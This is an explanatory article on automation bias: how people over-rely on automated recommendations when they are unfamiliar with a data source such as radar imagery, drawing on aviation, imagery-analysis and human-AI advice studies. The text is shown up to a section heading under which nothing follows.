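# Familiarity with a Data Source and Over-Reliance on Automated Recommendations

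## What counts as over-reliance, and what is familiarity with a data source?

An automated aid is any system that recommends an answer to a person who makes the final decision. Some aids mark suspicious areas on an X-ray; others warn a pilot of an engine fault or name the vehicles in a satellite picture. Most are right most of the time. Since the 1990s psychologists, and later computer scientists, have studied how people respond to wrong recommendations. Part of this research is about whether people accept more wrong recommendations when they have little practice reading the kind of data that they and the aid both look at.

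Suppose an analyst who has identified military vehicles in aerial photographs for ten years is given images from synthetic aperture radar, which sends out microwave pulses and builds a picture from the echoes. Metal corners show up as bright specks, smooth ground looks almost black, and a truck no longer looks much like a truck. Beside each image, an automated aid displays a label such as "tank" or "rocket launcher". The analyst knows as much about tanks as before, but she can no longer tell at a glance whether the label is right. Experimenters have tested this same change of images, but their results are hard to interpret without clear definitions, because "over-reliance" and "familiarity" can each mean several things.

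Over-reliance means following an aid more than its accuracy and one's own evidence warrant. It is visible when a person accepts a wrong recommendation that they could have rejected. If the radar image of a truck gives the analyst no reason to doubt the label "rocket launcher", accepting the label is a mistake, but it is hard to call it a bias.

The opposite of over-reliance is algorithm aversion, in which people reject automated advice they would have done better to follow. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, links over-reliance to a belief that the system is superior. It links algorithm aversion to confidence in one's own ability or a low opinion of the system's advice. Experts are prone to algorithm aversion. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) cites a forecasting finding that professionals valued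 algorithmic advice less than laypeople did and were less accurate as a result.

### Automation bias and the cockpit studies

Researchers usually call over-reliance on automated recommendations "automation bias", a term that comes from aviation. In the 1990s, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put professional pilots through simulated flights in "glass" cockpits, where screens and flight computers replace most of the dials. In their account, a biased pilot uses the automation's messages as a shortcut in place of "vigilant information seeking and processing", reading the message without checking the instruments.

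Over-reliance can lead to two kinds of error. In a commission error, a person acts on a wrong recommendation, as when the radar analyst reports a launcher because the aid wrongly labeled an object as one. In an omission error, a person misses something because the aid did not flag it, as when the aid marks nothing in a stretch of forest and the analyst overlooks a tank parked there.

Making some pilots formally accountable for their performance had no significant effect, but pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation against other cues more often and made fewer errors. The second finding comes from an after-the-fact comparison, so it may reflect the traits of careful pilots more than the effect of accountability. The pilots also tended to "remember" cues they had expected to see but that had not been there, which is a good reason to distrust people's reports of their own checking.

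*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on her work with Mosier, describes an experiment that shows the benefits and harms of an automated aid more clearly. In it, 80 undergraduates flew a simplified simulator. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map, and pressed buttons when certain events occurred. Half of them had a monitoring aid that announced the events and recommended a response. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong directive on six more. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right, so the evidence against each wrong directive was on the screen.

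Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, against 0.18 for students without it. They followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. But the aided group did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68. Aided students gave about eleven more correct responses on the 88 events that the aid handled correctly, and about six fewer on the twelve that it got wrong (5.6 against 11.8, by subtraction). The aid therefore helped on balance but also caused errors that hardly occurred without it.

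The students underestimated the aid's accuracy. They guessed around 81% or 82%, but it was 94% reliable both in announcing events and in its directives. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds. In a follow-up with 144 students, Skitka found that two-person crews made no fewer errors than people working alone.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, traces the spread of automation bias from aviation to medical decision support. It defines the bias as accepting automated recommendations while disregarding contradictory information, which somewhat underplays omission errors. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a policy paper on cars, aircraft and missile defence, uses the term for any tendency to over-rely on an automated system and includes both omission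 and commission errors.

### Three kinds of familiarity

A data source is the kind of input that a person must interpret, such as photographs, radar images or X-rays. Source familiarity, a skill of its own, is how practised someone is at reading a given data source without help. In *Using Eye Tracking Metrics and Visual Saliency Maps to Assess Image Utility*, Matzen, Haass and colleagues recorded the eye movements of people looking for targets in radar images. They found that professional radar analysts and novices had strikingly different search patterns.

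Domain expertise is knowledge and skill in the subject being judged, whatever the data source. The analyst in the opening case has plenty of it, since she knows which vehicles exist, how they differ and where armies tend to park them. Aid familiarity is experience with the aid, knowledge of it, or knowledge of AI systems in general.

A person can be familiar with a data source without being familiar with the domain or the aid. A geologist who maps fault lines from radar images every day has high source familiarity. If she had to identify armoured vehicles in those images with an aid she had never used, she would be a beginner in the domain and with the aid. She would know that a bright speck is probably a metal corner, but not what object it belongs to.

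Researchers often measure one of these, and readers then take the result as evidence about another. When Kahn and colleagues list "familiarity" among the causes of automation bias, they mean only aid familiarity, or familiarity with the technology. Using drivers and Tesla's Autopilot as their example, they warn that a little familiarity can make people overconfident in what a system can do. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* measures perceived expertise, which is how competent people feel and may not match how well they read data.

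Job titles can also be a poor measure of skill. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) treated 47 trained tutors as experts and compared them with 48 people recruited online. The task came from the tutors' own field: judging whether a tutor's praise of a student was effective. Without any aid, the tutors judged 69.6% of the items correctly and the online recruits 71.4%, a difference well within chance. The two groups treated the aid differently, but not because the tutors were better at the task.

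An experiment from November 2026, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, comes closer to the distinction. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) showed 240 people photographs of used cars, a list of specifications and an aid's verdict, and asked whether the cars were overpriced. They recorded knowledge of cars and familiarity with AI as separate variables. They also note that one buyer may get more out of the photographs and another out of the specifications, which is effectively source familiarity, but they did not measure how well each participant could read either one. Most of the field is further from the distinction. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were lay users or crowd workers. People new to a task are usually new to both its subject and its data, so comparing them with professionals cannot separate the two.

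### Measuring reliance

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) explains that many of the measures come from older research on human advice. In these studies, a person answers, sees a recommendation, and answers again. The switch rate is the share of trials in which the person changes the first answer after seeing the advice. Many researchers count only trials in which the first answer differed from the advice, since nobody can switch to an answer they already hold. The choice of denominator changes the switch rate considerably.

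For numerical answers there is a finer measure, the weight of advice, which *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) gives in its usual form:

weight of advice = (final answer − initial answer) / (advice − initial answer)

Suppose the analyst estimates that a vehicle is 6 metres long, the aid's estimate is 10, and she settles on 9. Her weight of advice is (9 − 6) / (10 − 6), or 0.75. A weight of 1 would mean that she adopted the advice, 0 that she ignored it, and 0.5, as *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) notes, that she averaged it with her own estimate. Because the weight depends on the initial estimate, a colleague who started at 8.8 and also settled on 9 would have a weight of only 0.17.

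The ratio can become extreme when the gap between the first answer and the advice is small, because that gap is the denominator. If the advice is 10, someone who moves from 9.9 to 9.5 scores −4. Researchers therefore trim the data, which can affect the results. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), a forecasting experiment, the weight of advice was 0.41 for a personal AI and 0.44 for a human expert, after gaps under five units were excluded and every ratio was forced into the range 0 to 1. A different calculation, which gives more influence to large gaps, produced 0.55 for the human expert.

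Neither the switch rate nor the weight of advice accounts for whether the advice was correct. To account for correctness, researchers measure the share of wrong recommendations that people follow, and they compare people's accuracy with the aid to an unaided baseline, which is how well the same or similar people do alone. Both measures are necessary, as the following example shows.

### A worked example

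Suppose an aid is right on 80 of 100 images, and a reader working alone is right on 60. If she always follows the aid, her accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, but she also accepts all 20 of its wrong recommendations. A measure based only on those 20 images would give her the highest possible score for bias, despite her improved accuracy.

To see what else the reader might have done, suppose that each image has only two possible answers and that her errors are independent of the aid's. Then both are right on 48 images, only the aid on 32, only the reader on 12, and neither on 8, so they disagree on 44.

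| How the reader uses the aid | Correct answers | Wrong recommendations in her final answers | Switches, out of 44 disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 60 | 8 of 20 | 0 |
| Follows it in half of the disagreements, picked at random | 70 | 14 of 20 | 22 |
| Always follows it | 80 | 20 of 20 | 44 |
| Follows it in a disagreement only when it is right | 92 | 8 of 20 | 32 |

A reader who never looks at the aid still "agrees" with eight of its wrong recommendations, because she makes the same mistakes on her own. The same thing happened in a study by Chen and colleagues, who used an aid that was right on 80% of items. On the items it got wrong, the error rate without any recommendation was 52% among tutors and 54% among non-tutors. With the aid's label on the screen, those rates rose to 66% and 76%. These increases of 14 and 22 points are the better estimate of the aid's effect. The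 non-tutors accepted more wrong advice but were also more accurate overall with the aid, at 74.2% against 70.3%, although this difference was only marginally significant with the bare label.

The random half-follower's over-reliance score depends on the definition. Chen and colleagues count every wrong answer that matches a wrong recommendation, so she over-relies in 14 of 20 cases, or 70%. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) uses only the cases where the person first disagreed with the aid, and measures the share of wrong recommendations she switched to, which is 6 of 12, or 50%. Raees and Papangelis divide the same six harmful switches by all 44 initial disagreements, which gives 14%.

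Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, raise a more basic objection to the usual approach, which is that it can lead to opposite diagnoses of the same result. If a person with an aid is more accurate than the person alone but less accurate than the aid alone, she seems to follow the aid too little. But researchers who look for the source of the lost accuracy often find that people accepted wrong recommendations, and so report over-reliance. Guo and colleagues define reliance as the probability of choosing the aid's answer when it differs from one's own, and they compare it with the rate of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information.

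In the example, that ideal rate is 32 out of 44, or 73%. The half-follower switches 50% of the time, so by this definition she *under*-relies on the aid, even though her answers include 14 of its 20 errors. She falls 22 answers short of the best possible 92. If she had switched just as often but always on the right images, she would have scored 82, so she loses ten answers by switching too seldom and twelve by switching on the wrong images. Guo and colleagues call the first loss reliance loss and the second discrimination loss. People in real experiments seem to have some ability to discriminate, though not much. In an experiment by Mishra and colleagues, car buyers rejected about 39% of the aid's wrong verdicts and 28% of its correct ones. Since three quarters of the verdicts were correct, the buyers rejected more than twice as many correct verdicts as wrong ones.

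The reader who always follows the aid is the hardest to classify. She over-relies when measured against the ideal rate of 73%, but that rate assumes a decision-maker who extracts everything the image contains, which an analyst in her first week with radar cannot do. If she cannot tell the 12 images on which the aid is wrong and she is right from the 32 on which the aid is right and she is wrong, always following the aid is her best policy, even though it means following 20 wrong recommendations. An experienced radar reader who also always follows the aid, but could have picked out those 12 images, is over-relying, although her switch rate and the share of wrong recommendations she follows would be the same as the new analyst's.

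## What happens when image readers move from photographs to radar?

Holly Zelnio and Mary Fendley, researchers at Wright State University, ran an experiment much like the case of the photo analyst who has to read radar. Thirty people classified military vehicles in photographs, infrared images and radar images, with either no help or an automated aid in one of four formats. The participants relied on the aid most for radar images, even though they trusted it least for those images.

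### From photographs to radar echoes

The three sensors differ in literalness, or how closely their images resemble what the eye would see. The electro-optical (EO) sensor is the most literal. It is in effect a digital camera that records visible light, so a truck in an EO image has much the same outline and shadow as it would to someone looking down from the aircraft.

Military infrared (IR) sensors mostly record heat. A truck that has just stopped has a bright engine and warm tyres, but after a cold night it may hardly stand out from the ground. Its outline usually stays visible, though painted markings may disappear. Someone who knows trucks can often still recognise one after learning that brightness represents temperature, unlike in a photograph.

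Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) is the least literal of the three because its images map radar echoes. The system places each point partly by its distance from the antenna, which it measures by how long the echo takes to return. If the top of a tower is closer to the aircraft than its base, the tower appears to lean towards the radar. A flat metal panel can disappear from the image if it reflects the pulse away from the antenna, and different corners of a vehicle appear bright when it turns by a few degrees.

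*An Examination of SAR Image Interpretation Aids* (Setter, Marciano and colleagues, 2008) lists more distortions. An object's size in the image may not match its real size, the distances between objects can be wrong, and a smooth surface can appear covered in dots of varying brightness. Armies accept these distortions because the radar works over very long distances and in any weather.

People can learn to read radar images, but it takes practice. In *Effects of Professional Visual Search Experience on Domain-General and Domain-Specific Visual Cognition*, Matzen, Haass and colleagues compared three groups of eight people: professional radar analysts, novices, and a group of mostly radar engineers, who typically worked with the images every week but did not search them for a living. Everyone looked for targets in 20 pairs of radar images, without an aid. Half of the pairs contained a target,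 so guessing would have scored about 50%. The novices scored 56.9%, the engineers 70.0% and the analysts 74.4%. The novices also took 22.4 seconds per pair, compared with 9.5 for the analysts.

### What the aid added

In Zelnio and Fendley's experiment, people did worse as the images became less literal. Across all conditions, they correctly classified 88.6% of EO images, 78.0% of IR images and 73.5% of SAR images. Their confidence in their answers and their trust in the aid fell in the same order.

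These averages hide how hard the radar images were, because they mix aided and unaided answers. Without the aid, participants got only 58.3% of the IR images and 45.6% of the SAR images right. There were five conditions, one without an aid and four with the different formats. If each condition contributed the same number of answers, the average accuracy with an aid follows from the reported means:

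accuracy with an aid = (5 × overall accuracy − accuracy without an aid) / 4

For radar this is (5 × 73.5 − 45.6) / 4, or about 80%, a gain of about 35 points. The same calculation gives a gain of about 25 points for IR and only about 2 for EO. The figures marked "derived" in the table come from this arithmetic, and Zelnio and Fendley did not report them.

| | EO | IR | SAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all conditions | 88.6% | 78.0% | 73.5% |
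| Accuracy without an aid | about 87% (derived) | 58.3% | 45.6% |
| Accuracy with an aid (derived) | about 89% | about 83% | about 80% |
| Gain from the aid (derived) | about 2 points | about 25 points | about 35 points |
| Mean confidence rating | 4.11 | 3.55 | 2.98 |
| Mean trust in the aid | 4.04 | 3.94 | 3.63 |

Working alone, the participants got more than half of the radar images wrong and were about 41 points less accurate on radar than on photographs. With an aid, the gap shrank to about nine points. Someone who saw only the aided scores might therefore think the participants could read radar nearly as well as photographs on their own.

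The gains are net figures, which can hide harm, as Skitka's experiment with students showed. A gain of 2 points on photographs could mean that, in every hundred answers, the aid corrected two and made no correct answers wrong, or that it corrected seven and made five wrong. The gains are also averages over four formats, so one format may have helped more than the others.

### Starting from the aid's answer or checking against it

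Zelnio and Fendley also asked how participants had used the aid. They call it anchoring when a person bases the decision on the aid's suggestion, and confirmation when the person decides first and then uses the aid to check.

Participants used confirmation for 75% of their correct answers on photographs and 62% on infrared images. On radar images, they used anchoring for 62% of their correct answers. Among wrong answers, they used anchoring for 54% on photographs, 47% on infrared images and 63% on radar images.

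The percentages for wrong answers are easy to misread because participants made more errors on some sensors than on others, so it helps to convert them into numbers of images using the derived accuracies above. Confirmation produced 75% of the correct EO answers, so anchoring produced at most 25% of them. By the same reasoning, anchoring produced at most 38% of the correct IR answers.

| Out of 100 images classified with an aid (derived) | EO | IR | SAR |
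|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that began with the aid's suggestion | at most 28 | at most 40 | about 62 |
| Wrong answers among these | about 6 | about 8 | about 12 |

Anchoring at least doubled from photographs to radar, as did the number of errors associated with it. The share of errors due to anchoring dips for IR, but the number of such errors does not, because readers made more errors overall with IR.

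On photographs, answers that began with the aid's suggestion were wrong at least 21% of the time, while the others were wrong at most 7% of the time. Anchoring on the suggestion may not have caused the difference, because harder photographs could produce both more anchoring and more errors. A participant looking at a blurred or half-hidden truck, for example, may have no first answer of their own. On radar, about 20% of the anchored answers and about 19% of the others were wrong, so forming an answer first was no longer associated with better results.

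The published results cannot show whether people accepted a larger share of the aid's wrong suggestions when they moved to radar, because the paper does not give the aid's error rate on each sensor. Two hypothetical error rates show how much the answer depends on this missing information. Both examples assume that an anchored error means the person accepted a wrong suggestion, which will usually be true.

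If the aid was wrong on 20 of every 100 images for both photographs and radar, participants who anchored accepted about 6 of the 20 wrong suggestions (30%) on photographs and about 12 of the 20 (60%) on radar. If it was instead wrong on 10 of every 100 photographs and 20 of every 100 radar images, they accepted about 60% of the wrong suggestions on both, and accepted a larger number on radar only because they received more.

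The second pattern is quite plausible outside the laboratory, where experimenters don't set the aid's error rate. Setter and colleagues note that the peculiarities of radar images make them hard for recognition software as well as for people. A vehicle's radar image changes a great deal with the angle, and no bank of stored images covers every possible target from every angle.

The aid's missing accuracy figure matters just as much for judging whether participants relied on it too heavily. They identified 45.6% of the radar images correctly alone and about 80% with help. If the aid was right 80% of the time, they did about as well as they would have by copying every suggestion, and people who can identify fewer than half of the vehicles on their own would have had trouble doing better. If the aid was right 95% of the time, they lost about 15 points by rejecting correct suggestions, which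 means they relied on it too little on radar, despite the anchoring.

### Low trust and heavy use

Participants' trust ratings were a misleading guide to how much they relied on the aid. They trusted it least on radar, yet based most of their radar answers on its suggestions. They used it mainly as a check on photographs, where they trusted it most.

The trust ratings are less surprising when compared with participants' confidence in their own answers. Trust in the aid fell by 0.41 points from photographs to radar, while confidence fell by 1.13. If both ratings used the same scale, trust was slightly below confidence on photographs (4.04 against 4.11) and well above it on radar (3.63 against 2.98). A participant could therefore trust the aid less on radar than on photographs and still trust it more than her own judgment. This is one possible reason for the anchoring, though the ratings alone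 do not show that people made this comparison.

Trust and performance also diverged in a study that compared only EO and SAR images. In *Human performance modelling for image analyst decision support design*, Zelnio and Fendley (2018) found that participants trusted the aid more on EO images but performed more accurately with it on SAR images. In the experiment with three sensors, however, the derived accuracy with an aid was higher on photographs. Which sensor gives higher aided accuracy probably depends on the images and the aid. The finding about trust is more consistent, since participants in both studies rated the aid lower on radar.

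The aid in the 2018 study made people more confident and more accurate but also slower, which was disappointing for a tool meant for military analysts, who have to decide quickly. The slowdown is mildly reassuring about over-reliance, however. Merely copying a label should take less time than working alone, so the extra seconds suggest that people did more than copy. They may have compared the aid's suggestion with the image, or they may just have spent the time reading a busier screen, and the total time isn't enough to tell which.

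Higher confidence is welcome only when the answer is right. An analyst who accepts a wrong label and becomes more confident as a result is less likely to look again or ask a colleague. To find out whether this happened, researchers would need to report confidence separately for correct and wrong suggestions on each sensor.

### Reference pictures beside the image

The format of an aid determines what a person can check. If the aid gives only a label, the reader has to judge it from the radar image and whatever she remembers about radar images. Adding reference pictures gives her something to compare the image with, which ought to matter most when the data source is unfamiliar.

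Setter and colleagues showed such pictures to analysts with a background in reading radar images. Each image contained 10 to 18 vehicles. A simulated aid circled some of them in red as targets, and it was correct for 80% of the vehicles it circled. In half of the blocks, the analysts could also open an "information window" beside the image that showed an ordinary photograph, a radar image and sketches of each type of vehicle.

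The window made no difference to accuracy. Analysts marked between 78% and 80% of the true targets in every condition, and wrongly marked 26% or 27% of the other vehicles. They did not simply copy the aid, but they accepted about 40% of the vehicles it wrongly circled.

The evidence that the window of reference pictures slowed analysts down is weaker than the report's summary suggests. Setter and colleagues state that analysts took 4.65 seconds per vehicle with the window and 3.85 without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. But in their table, those two averages belong to the two kinds of magnifying tool they were also comparing, and the averages for the window are 4.15 seconds with it and 4.35 without. Either the table has the wrong labels or the text has the wrong numbers.

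The researchers also tracked the eye movements of nine of the analysts. When these analysts used the window, they made an average of 14.7 fixations (moments when the eye rests on one spot) on the ordinary photograph, 7.6 on the radar picture and 0.6 on the sketches. They looked most often at the photograph, the most literal picture available, even though they had radar experience and the radar picture was the one that resembled what they had to judge.

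Readers with more practice looked at the window of reference pictures far less. The four who did the eye-tracking session before the main experiment averaged about 15 fixations on the window, while the five who had already spent up to two hours on the main experiment averaged 1.65. Setter and colleagues had expected newcomers to use the window more as they learned the system. Nine people are too few to establish the exact ratio, but a difference this large suggests that reference pictures are mostly a learning tool. An average over a whole session could miss a benefit that lasts only for the first few images.

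The window could also have made the aid's mistakes harder to catch. When an analyst clicked on a vehicle that the aid had correctly circled, the window opened with pictures of that vehicle, but when she clicked on a truck or bulldozer that the aid had wrongly circled, it opened with one of the three target vehicles, picked at random. She could scroll to the right pictures with the mouse wheel, but she first compared an ambiguous radar image with a picture of a military target. An analyst who is unfamiliar with a data source may be able to make out only a vague resemblance, so a reference picture chosen to match the aid's label can make a wrong label more convincing. Showing the most likely alternatives side by side would avoid this problem but make the screen more crowded.

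### Unfamiliar or just harder to read?

Zelnio and Fendley varied how literal the images were, but not how much practice people had with them. People usually have more practice with literal images, because nearly everyone has looked at photographs since childhood and hardly anyone has done the same with radar. In this experiment, however, 25 of the 30 participants reported experience with all three sensors. At face value, the heavy use of the aid on radar therefore came mostly from people who had experience with radar, which would count against familiarity as the explanation.

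Reported experience is a weak indicator of skill. Matzen and colleagues' radar engineers could truthfully have said that they had experience with radar images. They were not significantly less accurate than the professional analysts, but they took about 50% longer on each pair and spent a smaller share of that time looking at the part of the image that contained the target. Setter and colleagues recruited 25 people with a background in interpreting radar images but had to exclude five from the main analysis because their knowledge of radar targets was very superficial. In a college community, "experience" with SAR could mean years of work or a few images in a lecture.

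Without the aid, participants got 45.6% of the radar images right, about half their derived score on photographs. This suggests that many had little skill with radar, but the low score could reflect the quality of the images as well as a lack of practice. A radar image may contain less of the information that distinguishes one vehicle from another, so that even a reader with 20 years of practice would miss many of them. People would presumably also rely on an aid when looking at badly blurred photographs, and unfamiliarity with photographs would not be the reason.

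Differences in domain expertise are a weaker rival explanation. The same participants classified military vehicles with all three sensors, so their knowledge of vehicles did not change when the sensor did. But that knowledge may have mattered more on some images than on others. An analyst who knows how an army deploys its tanks can use a vehicle's position to identify it even when it appears only as a cluster of bright specks, while a student without that knowledge has less evidence to weigh against the aid's label. Anchoring doubled between photographs and radar, but the increase might therefore be smaller among military analysts, even those with no radar practice.

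Participants may not have described their use of the aid correctly. Anchoring and confirmation differ in the order of two mental steps, and someone who glances at the vehicle and the label within a second may not know which came first. The pilots who "remembered" cues that had never been there show that such reports can be badly wrong. People may also prefer to say that they decided for themselves, which is easier to believe about a clear photograph than about a radar image they could not read. If so, some of the confirmation reported for photographs was really anchoring, and the difference between the sensors is smaller than it looks.

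Eye tracking provides a partial check. In her doctoral research on these sensors, Zelnio collected eye-tracking data that supported her measures of how people used the aid. Zelnio, Frame and Fendley (2020) returned to the method in *Using Eye Tracking to Evaluate Decision Support Systems of Imagery Classification*. A recording can show whether someone studied the vehicle before turning to the aid, but not whether they had already made up their mind.

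Training would be the best way to test whether people anchor on the aid when reading radar because they lack practice or because the images lack the necessary detail, since it changes the reader and not the image. If the cause is lack of practice, people should anchor less as they learn and get better at rejecting the aid's wrong labels. If the cause is the images, training should make much less difference. Matzen and colleagues had novices, engineers and analysts search the same radar images, but their study did not include an aid that was sometimes wrong, which this test would need.

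## Why would an unfamiliar signal make people defer to an aid?

An analyst who reads radar images poorly has little evidence of her own to compare with an aid's label. She probably also feels less sure of herself, takes longer to check the label, and misses many of the aid's errors, so those errors don't lower her trust in it. Any of these could explain why Zelnio and Fendley's participants tended to start from the aid's answer on radar images. Not all of them are over-reliance, however, because having little evidence is a good reason to take advice.

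### When the person and the aid disagree

Take a task with two possible answers, such as "target" and "no target". The person is right with probability p and the aid with probability q, and their errors are independent. The chance that only the aid is right is q(1 − p), and the chance that only the person is right is p(1 − q). Dividing the first by the second gives the odds that the aid is right when the two disagree:

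odds = q(1 − p) / (p(1 − q))

These odds are above 1 whenever q is larger than p. Someone who knows the two averages but nothing about the particular image should therefore side with the more accurate party in every disagreement.

| | Person alone (p) | Aid alone (q) | Disagreements per 100 images | How often the aid is right in a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 87% | 80% | 28 | 37% |
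| Radar, aid as good as before | 60% | 80% | 44 | 73% |
| Radar, weakened aid | 60% | 55% | 49 | 45% |

The 87% unaided accuracy on photographs is derived from Zelnio and Fendley's results, and the other accuracies are hypothetical. When the analyst and the aid disagree, she should keep her own answer on photographs but switch to the aid's on radar, even though the aid is equally accurate on both. A sensible person would therefore adopt the aid's answers more often after moving to a data source she cannot read well.

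Deferring to the aid is dangerous when radar is hard for the aid as well as for the analyst, because a label from a weakened aid looks the same as any other. If she assumes that the aid is still right 80% of the time, she will switch to its answer in all 49 disagreements, gaining 22 correct answers and losing 27. *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Takayanagi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical financial example in which an extreme market event cuts a forecasting model's accuracy to 55%. Experts would still be right 65% of the time, but the turmoil shakes their confidence and they follow the model. By the rule above, the model would be right in only 40% of their disagreements.

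Much of the over-reliance that researchers report may be reasonable, because most participants are lay people and the aid is often better at the task than they are. But deferring is reasonable only if the aid is more accurate and the person has some reason to think so. Even then, it is not reasonable to accept errors that the person could have spotted without the aid.

The rule also leaves out a third option, giving no answer. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft Research asked people questions that an AI would probably get wrong, according to Tom's Guide's *I put ChatGPT to the test*. Nearly half the time, participants without the AI said they did not know. With it, most accepted its answer, and they became much more confident but no more accurate. A person with no idea of the answer loses no accuracy by accepting a suggestion, but an analyst who accepts one when they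 could have reported "unidentified vehicle" and asked for a second image replaces a useful warning with a guess.

### Shared mistakes and close calls

A person and an aid often make errors that are not independent. For example, a bright echo from a shipping container might look like a launcher to both. Suppose the analyst is right on 60 of 100 images and the aid on 80. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 8 images, but suppose both are wrong on 15. They then disagree on only 30 images, and the aid is right on 25 of those (83%). Siding with the aid is an even better policy than before, but the best score the pair could reach falls from 92 to 85, because neither can correct a mistake that both make.

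Shared mistakes also make agreement less informative. If the weakened aid and the analyst are both wrong on 30 images, they agree on 75 and are right on 45 of them. That is 60%, the same as her accuracy alone, so she is no more likely to be right when the aid agrees with her, though its agreement will probably feel like support. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, conclude that a person and an aid should work as a team only when they judge on different grounds. Otherwise, they suggest, the more accurate of the two should do the task.

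Averages also hide differences between images. Suppose the analyst's 87% on photographs consists of 95% on clear ones, which make up four fifths of the total, and 55% on blurred ones, while the aid is right on 80% of both. When they disagree, the aid is right 17% of the time on clear photographs and 77% of the time on blurred ones. If she keeps her own answers on the clear photographs and takes the aid's on the blurred ones, she will score 92%, which is better than either alone.

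To do this she has to know which images she is likely to get wrong. A beginner with radar may not, since she can confidently mistake a distortion for a vehicle. The aid can also skew her confidence. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *As Confidence Aligns* that people's confidence in themselves moved towards the confidence that an AI displayed, although immediate feedback on their decisions reduced the effect. An analyst who sees "tank, 95%" before she has judged the image may no longer have an independent sense of how hard it was to judge.

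### Self-confidence against trust

People rarely know p or q, so they go by how sure they feel and how much they trust the aid. Lee and See's review *Trust in automation* gives the usual definition of trust, an attitude of expecting someone or something to help one reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain. In the early 1990s, the psychologists John Lee and Neville Moray studied trust and self-confidence using a simulated orange juice plant, whose operators could control the pumps and heaters by hand or leave them to automation. *The Effects of Automation Expertise, System Confidence, and Image Quality on Trust* (Spain, 2009) recounts that trust alone did not predict which they chose. The best predictor in Lee and Moray's 1994 paper was the difference between trust in automatic control and self-confidence in manual control.

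On this account, a new data source can increase reliance without increasing trust in the aid, if it lowers self-confidence more than it lowers trust, as radar did in Zelnio and Fendley's experiment.

Three experiments in Patton (2023), *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, suggest that the task also has to feel harder. In a simulated warehouse, people used automation more when their trust was higher and their self-confidence lower. Making the task harder did not increase their use of automation, but it did not lower their self-confidence either. When people detected hostile ships at four levels of difficulty, their use of the aid differed between the easiest and hardest levels. An analyst who wrongly believes she can read radar might therefore rely on an aid too little, at least until she becomes less confident.

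Chong, Zhang and colleagues found in *Human confidence in artificial intelligence and in themselves* (2022) that people's confidence in themselves, not in the AI, determined whether they accepted its suggestions. The group describes the data in *Experimental data on trial-by-trial AI assistance, feedback, human confidence and decisions* (2022) and *Data on human decision, feedback, and confidence* (2023). They asked 100 people to solve 30 chess puzzles, choosing their own move before using the AI's help, and changed the AI's performance at puzzle 20. *Overcoming Medical Overuse with AI Assistance* (2024) found that trust in AI also mattered. Medical students who thought they had been less accurate on practice questions adopted more AI advice, as did those who trusted AI more.

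The clearest numbers come from Takayanagi and colleagues' own experiment. They asked 121 people to read short summaries of company earnings calls and predict whether the share price would rise or fall. Each participant made a prediction, saw an AI's prediction with a stated accuracy of 51% or 80%, and then gave a final answer. The table shows how often people switched when the AI's prediction contradicted their first answer.

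| First answer | AI's stated accuracy 51% | AI's stated accuracy 80% | AI's prediction correct | AI's prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High self-confidence | 16% | 30% | 28% | 21% |
| Low self-confidence | 40% | 45% | 41% | 43% |

When people felt unsure, they switched to the AI's answer about as often when it was barely more accurate than chance as when it was supposedly right 80% of the time, and they accepted wrong predictions as readily as correct ones. When they felt sure, they switched less often and were somewhat more selective. If unfamiliar images also make people less sure, an analyst who moves to radar may take more advice and become worse at choosing which advice to take.

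However, Takayanagi and colleagues measured confidence in a way that exaggerates its effect. People answered with a slider from −100 (the price will fall) to 100 (it will rise), and the distance from zero counted as their confidence. To switch sides, someone at 80 had to move the slider more than 80 points, while someone at 5 had to move it just over 5. The experimenters also didn't manipulate confidence directly, so harder summaries could have caused both the low confidence and the switching. A perceptual experiment partly addresses this second problem. In *What the eyes, confidence, and partner's identity can tell*, people judged the direction of moving dots and then saw a human's or a machine's answer. Their confidence was a better predictor of whether they changed their minds than the difficulty of the display was.

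Wiczorek and Meyer found that students' self-confidence after working alone did not predict how much they later followed either of two automated aids. The 80 students acted as quality inspectors, sorting good products from faulty ones by the length of vertical bars. Working alone at first, they were right on roughly 81% of the items, a figure converted here from sensitivity, a measure of how well someone can tell two categories apart. Half of them then got an aid that was right 90% of the time, and the other half got one that was right 70% of the time. Students trusted the weaker aid less than they trusted themselves, but they still followed some of its advice, and their accuracy dropped to about 79%.

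The students seem to have been right to give the weak aid some weight, although Wiczorek and Meyer think they should have ignored it and that they followed it out of a sense of teamwork. By the reasoning about blurred photographs, a perfect user would have followed the weak aid on close calls and scored about 84%. That would have meant moving the threshold for calling a product faulty by about 0.47 on Wiczorek and Meyer's scale. The students moved theirs by 0.45 on average, so they gave the aid about the right weight. They still did worse than before, perhaps because they followed the aid on the wrong items or looked less carefully once there was a label on the screen. They may also have been tired, since the aided block had 200 items and the unaided one only 60.

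### The cost of checking

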